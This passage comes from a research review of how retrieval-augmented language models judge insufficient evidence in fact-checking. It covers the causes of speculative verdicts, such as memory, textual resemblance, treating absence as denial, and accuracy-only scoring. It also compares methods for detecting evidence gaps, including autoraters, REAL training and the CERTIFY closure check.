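Models also often followed the text over their memory, even when the text was false. Llama 3 8B kept only 30% of its consistent, correct verdicts after reading the altered evidence, GPT-4o mini kept 40%, and DeepSeek-V3 kept the most, at 72%. If models always relied on memory over the evidence, these figures would be close to 100%.

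Sun and colleagues then used 3,995 claims about events after the models' training. The models had no memory of these events to overcome, so they should have accepted the evidence more readily. When Llama 3 8B had been consistently wrong about a claim, evidence corrected it 95% of the time for the new claims, compared with 31% for the older ones. But for Microsoft's Phi-4, the rate was lower for the new claims, at 24% compared with 43%. All the new claims were true, so a model inclined to answer "supported" would do well on them even without relying on the evidence.

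PAVE shows how models choose between memory and a text that contradicts it, but not what they do when the text lacks the relevant information, because its main experiments allowed only "supported" and "refuted" and left out cases in which a model abstained.

Memory may also affect how a model reads the passages. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of AI agents that assess other systems' work, suggests that a prior opinion can lead an agent to stop checking once it finds weak corroboration. This interpretation is based on differences between datasets, and the study did not measure the effect separately. If it is right, a model that already considers a claim true would need less evidence from the passages before answering "supported".

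### Related text passes for support

A model that judged by resemblance would accept near-miss evidence, whether or not it knew the missing fact.

In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu and colleagues tested whether training data can teach models to take incomplete evidence for sufficient. People who build fact-checking datasets need examples of insufficient evidence. They can leave the evidence blank, insert passages on another subject, or find passages on the right subject that don't contain enough information. A model trained on blank examples may learn only to recognise when evidence is blank.

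Qiu and colleagues' protocol, NEI-CAP (NEI for "not enough information"), keeps the supported and refuted examples comparable and changes only how the insufficient ones are made. They first trained DeBERTa, a small language model that sorts texts into categories, on scientific claims from SciFact, with a fixed marker in place of evidence in every insufficient example. They scored its use of the NEI label with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken uses.

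The model scored 1 on new examples with the marker and 0 on near-miss passages, which a keyword search had ranked highly for the claim. It never used the label on a near miss. The result was the same for two other small models and in all five training runs of each model. The pattern also appeared on HoVer, a dataset of multi-hop claims, when the packet lacked one necessary fact, the same kind of gap as in the Acme packets with one passage missing.

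These zeros show that the models had learned to look for the marker, but they don't show that resemblance misled them. A better test of resemblance comes from models whose insufficient training examples contained only passages about unrelated subjects, so text on the right subject always came with a decisive verdict. Qiu and colleagues tested these models on 54 near-miss packets that two annotators had confirmed to be insufficient. The models recognised 22% as insufficient, and called 57% "supported" and 21% "refuted". Models trained on near misses recognised 69%.

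Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, did much better before any such training, recognising 96% of the 54 packets with only a prompt. Part of that success came from overusing the label, which it gave to 45% of all test cases when only 35% should have had it. After fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) on examples with the marker, it recognised only 1% of the packets. After fine-tuning on a mixture of all the types, it recognised 86% and used the label about as often as it should. The failure therefore came from the training examples, and a model without this kind of training won't necessarily have it.

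This limits what NEI-CAP can explain. Many of the models that speculated in the tests by Pavlíček, Thakur and their colleagues were prompted general-purpose models that had not been fine-tuned on blank evidence. The vegan claim suggests that resemblance may still have misled them, but that was a single verdict, and NEI-CAP does not show how often prompted models make the same mistake.

One experiment on the same claims does show that the content of the evidence matters. Qiu and colleagues paired 114 claims first with their reference evidence and then with passages that annotators had confirmed to be insufficient. The model gave the reference verdict a lower probability when it saw the insufficient passages, so it was not judging by the claim alone. The two sets of passages also differed in length and style, which may explain part of the drop.

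Another way to study the problem is to remove parts of sufficient evidence and test whether models detect the omission. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) did this with fact-checking models, as Qiu and colleagues describe it. The advantage of this method is that nearly everything else in the packet stays the same.

Damaging a packet also carries a risk, because what remains may still settle the claim. The NEI-CAP annotators found a similar problem when they checked 250 near-miss packets that an automatic procedure had classed as insufficient. About 11% supported the claim, refuted it, or were ambiguous or otherwise invalid. So when a model appears to speculate on an automatically built test, it may sometimes be reading the evidence correctly.

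### Silence passes for denial

A missing record sometimes justifies the answer "no". If a passenger's name is not on the complete list of people who boarded a flight, that person was not on board. But someone missing from a list of only the first 20 passengers may still have been on board.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, set out when this inference is valid. They give the example of a question about whether any paper at a conference called MLConf 2024, in any of its tracks, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The reader sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The proper answer depends on where the list came from:

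| Source of the list | What it covers | Proper answer |
|---|---|---|
| The official index for the whole conference | Every title in every track | No |
| The top 20 results of a keyword search | Some titles | Unknown |
| The official index for the main track | Every title in one track | Unknown |

The record must therefore be complete for whatever it covers, and it must cover everything the question asks about. The main-track index meets only the first condition.

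To test models on this distinction, Min and colleagues wrote 2,500 pairs of examples set in invented worlds. The examples in each pair had the same question and observed facts, none of which supported a "yes". They differed only in how they described the record's coverage, which made the right answer "no" in one and "unknown" in the other.

With a plain prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly answered "no" in 41% of the cases where the record did not settle the question. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 37% and Gemma 4 12B in 76%. The opposite error, answering "unknown" when the record justified a "no", was less common in all three models, at 12%, 22% and 1% respectively.

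The hardest records included no statement of whether they were complete or partial, so the models had to infer this from the type of source. Across four ways of prompting, the models answered 82–100% of the complete cases correctly but only 0–28% of the partial ones. They usually treated a record as complete unless something clearly indicated otherwise.

In another version of the test, the models had to describe what the question covered and what the record covered before giving a judgement. When the final judgement was wrong, the earliest mistake was most often in the description of the record (45–72% of errors). This suggests that the models often misjudge the source, although a written description may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

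Stating the rule in the prompt helped, but partly by making the models more cautious. Claude Haiku's false denials fell from 41% to 13%, while its unnecessary "unknown" answers rose from 12% to 20%. An added instruction to prefer "unknown" cut Qwen's false denials from 27% to 13% but raised its unnecessary "unknown" answers from 13% to 31%.

Min and colleagues found similar errors with real conference proceedings. When given only some of the titles and a plain prompt, Claude Haiku correctly answered "unknown" in 20% of cases and Gemma in 1%. Qwen did so in 74% of cases, but it also answered "unknown" for 65% of the complete lists.

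In fact-checking, a model that makes this mistake will answer "refuted" when the passages simply don't mention the claim. The premise denials in the *Minecraft* test are nearly the same mistake.

Even a very large source often neither supports nor contradicts a claim. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5 mini write encyclopaedia articles from memory and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, it supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. A checker that treated missing evidence as contradiction would therefore reject many claims that Wikipedia does not contradict.

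A false story about Acme is also hard to check if someone invented it today, because there may be no document anywhere that denies it. According to Qiu and colleagues' summary, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych argue in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) that fact-checking datasets build in assumptions about whether evidence is available and sufficient. When a dataset is made from published fact-checks, a journalist has usually already looked for the evidence. A system that checks a rumour on the day it appears doesn't have that help. It may find no other coverage whether the rumour is false or is a true report that nobody else has covered yet.

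A system can score well even if it treats a lack of evidence as evidence against a claim. In the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, most claims had the label "refuted", and systems also gave this answer most often when human readers considered the evidence insufficient. The systems may have treated the lack of evidence as refutation, or they may simply have favoured the most common label.

### Scores that reward a guess

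The remaining explanation is about what developers reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because most tests score a wrong answer no lower than declining to answer.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away *c* points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for abstaining. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

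*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores 0, only when the probability of being right, *p*, is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% for a 3-point penalty and 90% for a 9-point penalty. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

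Ordinary accuracy corresponds to *c* = 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. They note that retrieval does not remove the problem, because this kind of marking still rewards guessing when the search fails to produce a confident answer.

Fact-checking is slightly different because "not enough information" can be the correct label. If a test marks verdicts only as right or wrong, the best strategy is to choose the label the claim most likely has in the dataset. Few claims in the AVeriTeC competition were labelled "not enough evidence", so even a system that detected that its retrieved evidence was insufficient would usually have scored higher on accuracy by answering "refuted".

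Training can also lead a model to take incomplete evidence for sufficient. Deng and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B, with claims that always came with enough evidence to settle them, so abstaining was never the right answer. The model's initial accuracy on FEVER rose from 83.1% to 96.2%. But after the evidence it cited was first removed, it still gave the original label for 85.8% of the claims, compared with 46.7% before fine-tuning. A developer who looked only at initial accuracy would have preferred the fine-tuned model.

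Scoring models by accuracy can penalize a method that reduces errors. In a later study, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. They had each model answer every question twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. All four models made fewer errors this way, but their accuracy also fell because some of the discarded answers had been right. When the prompt stated a penalty for errors and the scoring applied it, the method improved every model's score.

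The same experiment tested whether telling models the penalty is enough to stop them from guessing. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, each model scored below 0 without the remedy, so it would have done better by declining every question.

Smaller models responded even less to the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

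Moon then gave the models a proposed answer, the probability that it was correct, and the scoring rule, so they didn't have to estimate their own chances. They only had to decide whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. The models failed to apply the rule even when given the probability, so poor knowledge of when they were right was not their only problem.

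These results show that a better scoring rule will not work by itself. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes of an equivalent rule that an incentive does not ensure that a model can accurately estimate its probability of success. The results do not refute the argument about training, because a model that developers have selected for accuracy over many rounds of development may keep guessing when a single prompt states new rules.

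The argument has a further gap for RAG, because the threshold concerns whether an answer is likely to be true, not whether the packet supports it. If a model is 95% likely to be right about a well-known claim from memory alone, then with a 3-point penalty for wrong answers it should answer, even if the packet contains nothing relevant. This speculative verdict would count as a good decision under the scoring rule. A test meant to discourage such verdicts has to score the model against what the packet establishes.

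### Telling the causes apart

The four explanations can all apply to the same verdict. When a well-known claim comes with a near-miss packet, the model may remember the missing fact, find familiar names in the passages, and have learned that abstaining is not rewarded. An experiment can separate these causes only by changing one while holding the others fixed.

| Suspected cause | What an experiment could change | Result that would support it | Possible complication |
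|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Replace real names and facts with invented ones | Fewer speculative verdicts | Invented names may make a model more cautious |
| Resemblance | Reword the passages so that they share fewer words with the claim | Fewer "supported" verdicts | Rewording may make the passages harder to understand |
| Silence | Change only whether the record is complete | "Refuted" even when the record is partial | The description of the record may itself act as a hint |
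| Scoring | Raise the penalty for a wrong answer | More abstention | A prompt cannot undo the effects of training |

Min and colleagues come closest to isolating one cause. They use invented worlds, about which a model has little to remember, and keep the facts the same within each pair. Models still make false denials at rates of 37–76%, so they can misjudge incomplete evidence even without relevant memories. The study doesn't measure how much memory contributes when the facts are real.

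The direction of a model's errors can also help identify their cause. A model that treats missing evidence as refutation should answer "refuted", while one that judges by resemblance should more often answer "supported". The NEI-CAP models trained on unrelated passages labeled 57% of the near misses "supported" and 21% "refuted", which fits resemblance better. Memory can produce either verdict, since a model may remember the claim as true or false. Errors can also lean toward a dataset's dominant label, as in AVeriTeC.

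Memory, resemblance and silence affect which verdict seems right and how likely it seems, whereas scoring affects how likely a verdict has to seem before the model gives it. A higher penalty could therefore reduce speculative verdicts even if memory had produced all of them, so a fall in speculation after raising the penalty would not show that scoring was the original cause.

None of the experiments described here varies all four conditions on the same claims. With two settings for each condition, that would take 16 versions of every claim. People would also have to check the packets, since a passage that still settles the claim would make a correct verdict look like speculation.

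## Can a system detect the gap without searching again?

A system can often detect from its packet alone that the evidence is insufficient, but no method tested so far is reliable. Some methods ask a language model to judge whether the packet is sufficient, and sometimes also use the model's confidence in its answer. Others train the model to abstain when evidence is missing. Still others list the facts an answer needs and look for each one in the passages. Any of these methods can accept an insufficient packet or reject a sufficient one.

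### Asking a model to judge the packet

The simplest sufficiency judge is a language model with a suitable prompt. Joren and colleagues call theirs an autorater, and used it to sort the contexts in their study. The prompt contains the question, its date, the context and one worked example, and tells the model to proceed as follows:

1. List the smaller questions that lead to a judgement, including any about hidden assumptions or arithmetic.
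2. Answer each of them.
3. Write a short explanation, then return 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient.

The question in the worked example is what year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. According to the context, the British Railways Board published the book and operated from 1963 to 2001. The right label is 1 because the context contains both facts and the connection between them.

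When judging whether the context was sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels in 93% of the 115 test cases. It rated four insufficient contexts as sufficient and four sufficient contexts as insufficient. Without the worked example, its accuracy fell to 87%.

FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper judge with 24 billion parameters, reached 87.8%. It cannot process long texts, so Joren and colleagues split each context into pieces and counted the whole as sufficient if any piece was. This can fail on multi-hop questions, since the necessary facts may be in different pieces.

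Two other checks did worse, even though they used the reference answer. Looking for the answer's wording in the context gave 80.9% accuracy, and a model trained to test entailment gave 82.6%.

The 93% figure does not hold for every kind of question. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, tested GPT-4o with the autorater's prompt on 11 sets of questions, and its accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. One of the two lowest scores came from a version of Musique that pairs answerable questions with very similar unanswerable ones, where guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o may be a weaker judge than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a developer should still test a judge on the kinds of questions it will be used on.

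### Stricter prompts

A longer prompt can make a model judge evidence more carefully, but the model may then reject good evidence too. Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *INTEGROUND* with 1,625 claims that each need several pieces of evidence. Models had to decide whether a packet of evidence established the claim. Each packet was complete, complete with distracting passages added, incomplete, or missing at least some of the evidence and containing distractors.

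Adding distractors to complete packets usually changed the results by only a few percentage points, but removing evidence caused more problems. For example, one claim was that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer. The complete packet stated that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth, that a hemisphere of the earth is a place, and that a place has the most sunlight in summer. When only the first statement remained, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet still accepted the claim, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected it.

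Cheng and colleagues then compared three prompts for GPT-4o. In the basic prompt, they asked for a label based only on the evidence. In the checklist prompt, they told the model to assess relevance, completeness and repetition. In the step-by-step prompt, they told it to work out what the claim required, what the evidence provided and what was missing. The table gives the percentage of packets that GPT-4o judged correctly.

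| Source of the claims | Packet | Basic | Checklist | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (science facts) | Complete | 97.4 | 88.2 | 88.8 |
| | Incomplete | 34.4 | 62.9 | 57.4 |
| WiCE (claims from Wikipedia) | Complete | 68.4 | 49.8 | 53.0 |
| | Incomplete | 85.3 | 96.8 | 90.9 |
| HotpotQA | Complete | 82.2 | 79.4 | 78.4 |
| | Incomplete | 74.8 | 87.4 | 79.6 |
| Musique | Complete | 48.0 | 44.6 | 51.4 |
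| | Incomplete | 84.2 | 90.8 | 88.0 |

Both longer prompts caught more incomplete packets from every source. They also rejected more complete packets, except for the step-by-step prompt on Musique. The checklist was clearly worthwhile for the science facts, where it caught 28.5 percentage points more of the incomplete packets and rejected 9.2 points more of the complete ones. On WiCE, it caught 11.5 points more of the incomplete packets but rejected 18.6 points more of the complete ones, and GPT-4o rejected half of the complete packets when given the checklist.

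The low scores on science facts partly reflect a very strict standard. For example, a packet counts as incomplete if it omits the statement that a hemisphere is a place, which few readers would need to be told. A model that accepts such a packet is using common knowledge.

### Naming the missing fact

Jain and Garimella ask what is missing before they ask whether the context is sufficient. They found that a model's answer often changes from one run to the next. For example, one question asked how much Metallica earned from its 2004 tour, and the context said that the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. In one run, the model classified the context as sufficient. In another, its output pointed out that the figure covered all the band's earnings that year. This objection is reasonable, although the dataset labels the context sufficient.

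Their method, identify-then-verify, therefore uses several runs:

1. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the question and context five times and describes any missing information.
2. A program compares the descriptions by meaning and selects the one closest to the others.
3. GPT-4o checks whether the context really lacks that information.
4. If GPT-4o finds the information, the system labels the context sufficient. Otherwise, it labels it insufficient.

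The check in step 3 matters because a model can identify a gap that doesn't exist. On some datasets, the check corrected more than a third of the errors the system would have made with step 2 alone.

The method did better than the autorater on nine of the 11 sets of questions. The gain was small on HotpotQA (85.2% against 84.0%) and large on the paired version of Musique (72.1% against 59.5%) and on questions about BBC articles (78.8% against 63.9%). But it did much worse on FaithEval (57.6% against 78.1%), which tests whether models keep to the text they are given.

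Many of the FaithEval errors came from a disagreement over what counts as sufficient context. For example, one question asks for something teachers are at high risk for. The dataset's creators had removed a sentence about burnout and labelled the context insufficient, but the remaining text still described occupational stress as a hazard for teachers. GPT-4o accepted that as an answer. Joren and colleagues' definition arguably supports GPT-4o, since it requires only that the context establish some plausible answer.

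When Jain and Garimella told GPT-4o to reject inferences and accept only explicit statements, its accuracy on FaithEval rose to 90.2%. However, all the FaithEval cases they used had insufficient evidence, so a judge that always answered "insufficient" would have scored 100%. The stricter wording also raised accuracy from 69.5% to 84.1% on SQuAD v2, another set of questions about short texts. They report results with this wording only for these two datasets, so it may have lowered accuracy on the others.

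The procedure can also fail when the model names the wrong gap. Suppose the Acme packet lacks the passage that places Alder in France, but most of the five descriptions name the founder's birthplace as the missing fact. GPT-4o would find "Mira was born in Alder" and conclude that nothing was missing. The system would then label the packet sufficient without checking which country Alder is in.

### Combining sufficiency with confidence

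A system with sufficiency labels could abstain whenever the label is "insufficient". This prevents many wrong answers but also loses some right ones. As an invented example, suppose a model answers 100 questions, and a perfect judge labels each question's packet as sufficient or insufficient.

| Evidence | Questions | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Insufficient | 40 | 16 | 24 |

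If the system answers all 100 questions, it gets 70% right. If it abstains on the 40 with insufficient evidence, it gets 54 of the remaining 60 right, or 90%. Abstaining avoids 24 wrong answers but also loses 16 right ones.

The model's confidence can help recover some of those 16. Suppose its confidence is high on 10 of the 40 questions, and it gets eight of them right. If the system also answers these 10, it gets 62 of 70 right, or 88.6%. Choosing which questions to answer in this way is called selective answering, and the share of questions answered is the coverage.

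Joren and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to combine the sufficiency label with the language model's confidence and predict wrong answers. The system abstains when the combined score falls below a chosen threshold. A hospital could set the threshold high and accept many abstentions, while a tool for creative writing could set it low.

For Gemini and GPT models, confidence was measured by asking for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. Open models were sampled 20 times on each question, then asked to assess whether their answers were correct.

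Adding the sufficiency label to confidence raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2–10% in the better cases, compared with using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the gain was more than 10% for Gemma 2 27B when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right, and more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. The label did not help Gemma on Musique, where its weight in the fitted model was zero. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, and its confidence alone already predicted most of the errors.

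These gains in accuracy don't add support for the answers, so the eight recovered in the example are still speculative. A high enough confidence score can outweigh a label of "insufficient", which may suit someone who just wants a likely answer. A fact-checker who has to show evidence for each verdict should instead abstain whenever the packet is insufficient, even though this loses all 16 right answers.

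A fact-checking experiment shows that abstaining gains little when a model already does well. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a system built on GPT-5.4 that gathers evidence with search and other tools, then returns "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain". The set of evidence is not fixed in advance, but the model decides whether to abstain by judging the evidence it has collected.

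On 95 claims, Yang's system abstained on six and was right on 87 of the other 89 (97.8%). A simpler system that also searched but always gave a verdict was right on 93 of the 95 (97.9%). It made only two errors, so it was right on at least four of the six claims where Yang's system abstained.

The test was too easy to show much benefit from abstaining, since GPT-5.4 got 96.8% of the claims right without tools. It also scored verdicts by whether they were true, so it does not show how many of them the evidence supported. Yang found that five of the six abstentions involved evidence from ordinary web pages, news or forums, but most of the claims the system answered relied on such sources too.

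### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also train the model itself to abstain, without a separate judge. In tests by Deng and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning made Llama less likely to abstain. Their training method, REAL, uses each claim twice, first with the full text and the correct verdict, then with the reference evidence removed and "not enough information" as the correct answer.

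Let *c* be the claim, *S* the sentences in the text, *E*\* the reference evidence and *l*\* the correct label. Training tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

−log *P*(*l*\*, *E*\* | *c*, *S*) − log *P*(NEI, ∅ | *c*, *S* without *E*\*)

The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to the right verdict and evidence. The second is small when, after the evidence is removed, the model gives a high probability to "not enough information" (NEI) and cites no sentences (∅). A model therefore can't keep both terms small by always repeating its verdict or always abstaining.

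This only works if the reference evidence is complete. If another sentence in the text also establishes the claim, the model learns to abstain when it should decide. Deng and colleagues therefore had three other language models look for supporting sentences, and they added a sentence to the reference evidence if at least two of the models selected it.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER in this way and measured its immediate sensitivity, the share of accuracy a model loses once the sentences it cited are removed. REAL raised this from 43.79% to 99.06%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 10.75%. After one removal, the REAL model still gave the original label for about 0.9% of the claims. Its sensitivity was also above 92% on three datasets it had not trained on.

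To show any loss of accuracy from training on examples that lacked evidence, the table compares the REAL model with a version trained the same way but without those examples. It shows how often each gave the correct label when it had the full text.

| Dataset | Without those examples | REAL | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.1% | 95.7% | −0.4 |
| SciFact | 91.1% | 89.4% | −1.7 |
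| Check-COVID | 91.1% | 88.9% | −2.2 |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.8% | 74.9% | −9.9 |

The loss is small except on Climate-FEVER, where the evidence consists of isolated sentences from several sources. A model may need background knowledge to connect such sentences, and REAL discourages it from using that knowledge. Or the evidence may not have been quite sufficient, in which case some of the lost verdicts were speculative and the model was right to give them up. We can't tell from the accuracy figures which explanation is correct. The REAL model still did better on Climate-FEVER than Llama did before any fine-tuning (69.4%).

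A model that follows REAL's rule strictly should abstain even if it lacks only a passage saying that Lyon is in France. Abstaining could lose more correct answers on multi-hop questions like those in Musique, where GPT-4o was often right despite insufficient context.

Deng and colleagues left out claims originally labelled "not enough information" and tested the model by deleting sentences, much as they had in training. They have therefore not shown that it would recognise a packet left incomplete by a failed search. In Qiu and colleagues' work on blank evidence, models learned to recognise one kind of insufficient example but failed on another, which is a reason for caution. REAL's examples are more realistic, though, because the rest of the text stays on the subject.

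Adding "I don't know" answers to the training data is not enough by itself to make a model abstain more often. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned a small Mistral model on 2,000 questions, after replacing the answers to 400 of those with insufficient context with "I don't know". On HotpotQA, the model's abstention rate fell from 9.2% to 2%, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 44.2% to 56.8%. The results on Musique were similar.

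The remaining training examples may explain this failure. Only about 44% of the HotpotQA questions they were drawn from had sufficient context, so around 1,100 of the 2,000 examples probably lacked it. If so, some 700 of these still trained the model to answer. Joren and colleagues also selected the version of the model with the highest share of right answers, which favours answering over abstaining. REAL is more consistent, since the right response without the evidence is always to abstain.

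### Checking for each required fact

The remaining approach makes the requirements explicit. Zhang (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, describes a system called CERTIFY that breaks a question into single facts and answers only if the passages provide enough of them to reach the answer. It works as follows:

1. A language model that sees only the question lists the facts needed and how they depend on each other.
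2. The system searches for one fact at a time and uses each value it finds in later queries. It reads up to 20 passages per fact.
3. The model reads each passage and either extracts the required value or reports that it is not there.
4. The system checks that the passage is about the right person or thing. Usually the passage's title must name it, but in some settings the model can confirm the match instead.
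5. An ordinary program works out whether the accepted facts lead to an answer.
6. If they do, the program removes unnecessary passages and the model answers from the rest. If not, the system abstains and reports which fact is missing.

CERTIFY does its own searching, but the decision in step 5 uses only the passages already collected and needs no model. Let *F* be the facts stated in the accepted passages, and *R* a set of rules, each for deriving one fact from others. The closure of *F* under *R* is the smallest set that contains *F* and the result of every rule whose required facts are all in the set. The evidence is sufficient if the closure contains the answer.

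One of Zhang's questions compares two films, *Je fais le mort* and *Red Roses, Red Lips, Red Wine*, and asks whose director has the later birth date. It requires four facts:

- Jean-Paul Salomé directed *Je fais le mort*.
- Salomé was born in 1960.
- Paul Martin directed *Red Roses, Red Lips, Red Wine*.
- Martin was born in 1899.

For each film, a rule combines the director's name and birth date to link that date to the film. Another rule requires both dates and gives the answer. Given all four facts, the program first adds the two dates, then the answer, *Je fais le mort*. It then stops because the rules produce nothing more.

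If no passage gives Salomé's birth date, the program can still add the date for Martin's film, but the comparison rule needs both dates, so it doesn't apply and the closure does not contain the answer. CERTIFY abstains and reports the missing fact as "When was Jean-Paul Salomé born?" When Zhang removed this date from the available passages, three other search systems still gave an answer.

A simpler program that recorded only that each date is connected to the answer could not distinguish a question that needs both dates from one that either date alone can answer. Zhang proves that any rule limited to such pairwise connections fails on some questions of this kind.

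To test the system, Zhang paired each answerable question with a copy for which the deciding fact was missing from the available passages. Zhang left out questions that the models could answer from memory. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, CERTIFY with the small model Qwen3-8B answered about 80% of the answerable questions and 8% of the unanswerable ones. With a single search and an instruction to abstain, the same model answered about 64% of the answerable questions and 33% of the unanswerable ones. On Musique, the figures were about 38% and 8% for CERTIFY, and 40% and 21% for the single search. Some of the improvement comes from CERTIFY's more thorough searching.

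On the answerable questions that CERTIFY chose to answer, the model was right 80.0% of the time when it used the certified passages and 56.7% when it read everything retrieved. Neither figure is CERTIFY's overall accuracy, because both exclude the questions on which it abstained. The certified version also included the value found at each step, which makes answering easier. Without those values, accuracy was 74.0% on a slightly smaller set of answers, compared with 59.3% for everything retrieved, so removing unnecessary passages helped on its own.

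CERTIFY was no better than a strong sufficiency judge at deciding when to answer. Zhang applied the closure and a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash to the same retrieved passages and answers, and the results differed by less than one percentage point overall. The closure's advantage is that it needs no further model call and identifies the missing fact. Where Zhang could check, it identified the deleted fact 87.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% for a random choice.

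CERTIFY comes with a mathematical guarantee that it answers only when the packet is sufficient, and abstains only when evidence is missing or a passage fails the check in step 4. The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The search has found all the necessary passages.
- The list of required facts is correct.
- The model has read each passage correctly, and each fact has only one true value.

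These conditions often fail. The search found all the reference passages for 95.1% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, but for only 52.8% of those in Musique. Even when the search had found them all, CERTIFY certified an answer for only 88.0% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 62.1% of the Musique questions. When CERTIFY answered an unanswerable question, the usual cause was a misread passage, often one about a different person or thing. The guarantee also covers only what the packet states, so CERTIFY can certify a false answer from an outdated page.

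The task is harder with a larger store. Zhang repeated the test with 21 million Wikipedia passages. A decision counted as correct if the system correctly answered an answerable question or abstained on an unanswerable one, so a system that always abstained would score 50%. With Qwen3-8B, CERTIFY scored 63.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 58.6% on HotpotQA and 50.0% on Musique.

### Costs and limits

The methods differ widely in how much work they add and in what they tell the user.

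| Method | Work for each question | Preparation | Names the missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorater | One call to a model | A prompt with a worked example | Only in its explanation |
| Identify-then-verify | Five calls to a small model and one to a large one | Prompts, with a chosen standard of proof | Yes |
| Selective answering | A sufficiency label and a confidence estimate, which can take more than 20 calls | Labelled answers to fit the combined score | No |
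| REAL | Nothing extra | Fine-tuning, which requires access to the model | No |
| CERTIFY | 17 to 22 calls in all, including reading the passages | A prompt with four examples | Yes |

An autorater is the easiest option to add to an existing system, including one built on a commercial model that the developer cannot retrain. REAL may cost less in the long run for a system that handles many claims. CERTIFY's extra calls are easier to justify when someone will act on knowing which fact is missing.

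Detecting a gap can reduce unsupported answers, but it adds no facts to the packet. In the invented example, 40 questions still lack a supported answer even with a perfect judge. The same is true of the Musique questions where CERTIFY's search missed a passage that nothing else in the packet could replace. A perfect judge could only abstain on them, and the missing facts would have to come from another search.

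## How does a system decide to search again, and what does it search for?

When the retrieved evidence lacks a fact, a system that can search again must decide whether to do so and what query to use. Designs from 2022 to 2025 improved the queries, but few decided whether to search by checking what evidence was missing. Some searched after every reasoning step, while others searched when the model had low confidence in its next words or when the retrieved passages looked irrelevant. A system following any of these rules can still stop searching while evidence is missing.

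### The active retrieval loop

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, describe active retrieval as deciding when to search, and for what, while the model writes its answer. In general terms it is a loop:

1. Judge the current state by comparing what the question or claim requires with what the packet contains.
2. Decide whether to search again.
3. If so, write a query for what is missing.
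4. Update the packet with the passages that the search returns, and go back to step 1.
5. Stop when the packet is sufficient or the budget of searches has run out, then answer or abstain.

For the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France, an ideal run takes three searches.

| Search | Query | Passage found | What remains open | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The claim itself | Mira founded Acme | Where Mira was born | Search again |
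| 2 | Where was Mira born? | Mira was born in Alder | Which country Alder is in | Search again |
| 3 | Which country is Alder in? | Alder is a city in France | Nothing | Stop, "supported" |

Each new query uses a name from the previous passage. If the store has no passage on Alder, the third search returns something else and the same fact is still missing. The system then needs a limit on searches, and if it reaches that limit without finding the fact, the correct verdict is "not enough information".

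*DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that gives research agents misleading evidence, defines the search loop formally. After *t* searches, the history *H*ₜ contains the question, the queries and the text they returned. A policy uses *H*ₜ to choose either another query or "stop", up to a limit of *B* searches. The question is settled when only one answer fits the true facts found so far. After the second search in the table, both "supported" and "refuted" still fit, and the third search leaves only "supported". The policy can stop before the question is settled or keep searching afterwards. The designs below base this decision on other signals, and differ mainly in which ones they use.

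### Searching after every reasoning step

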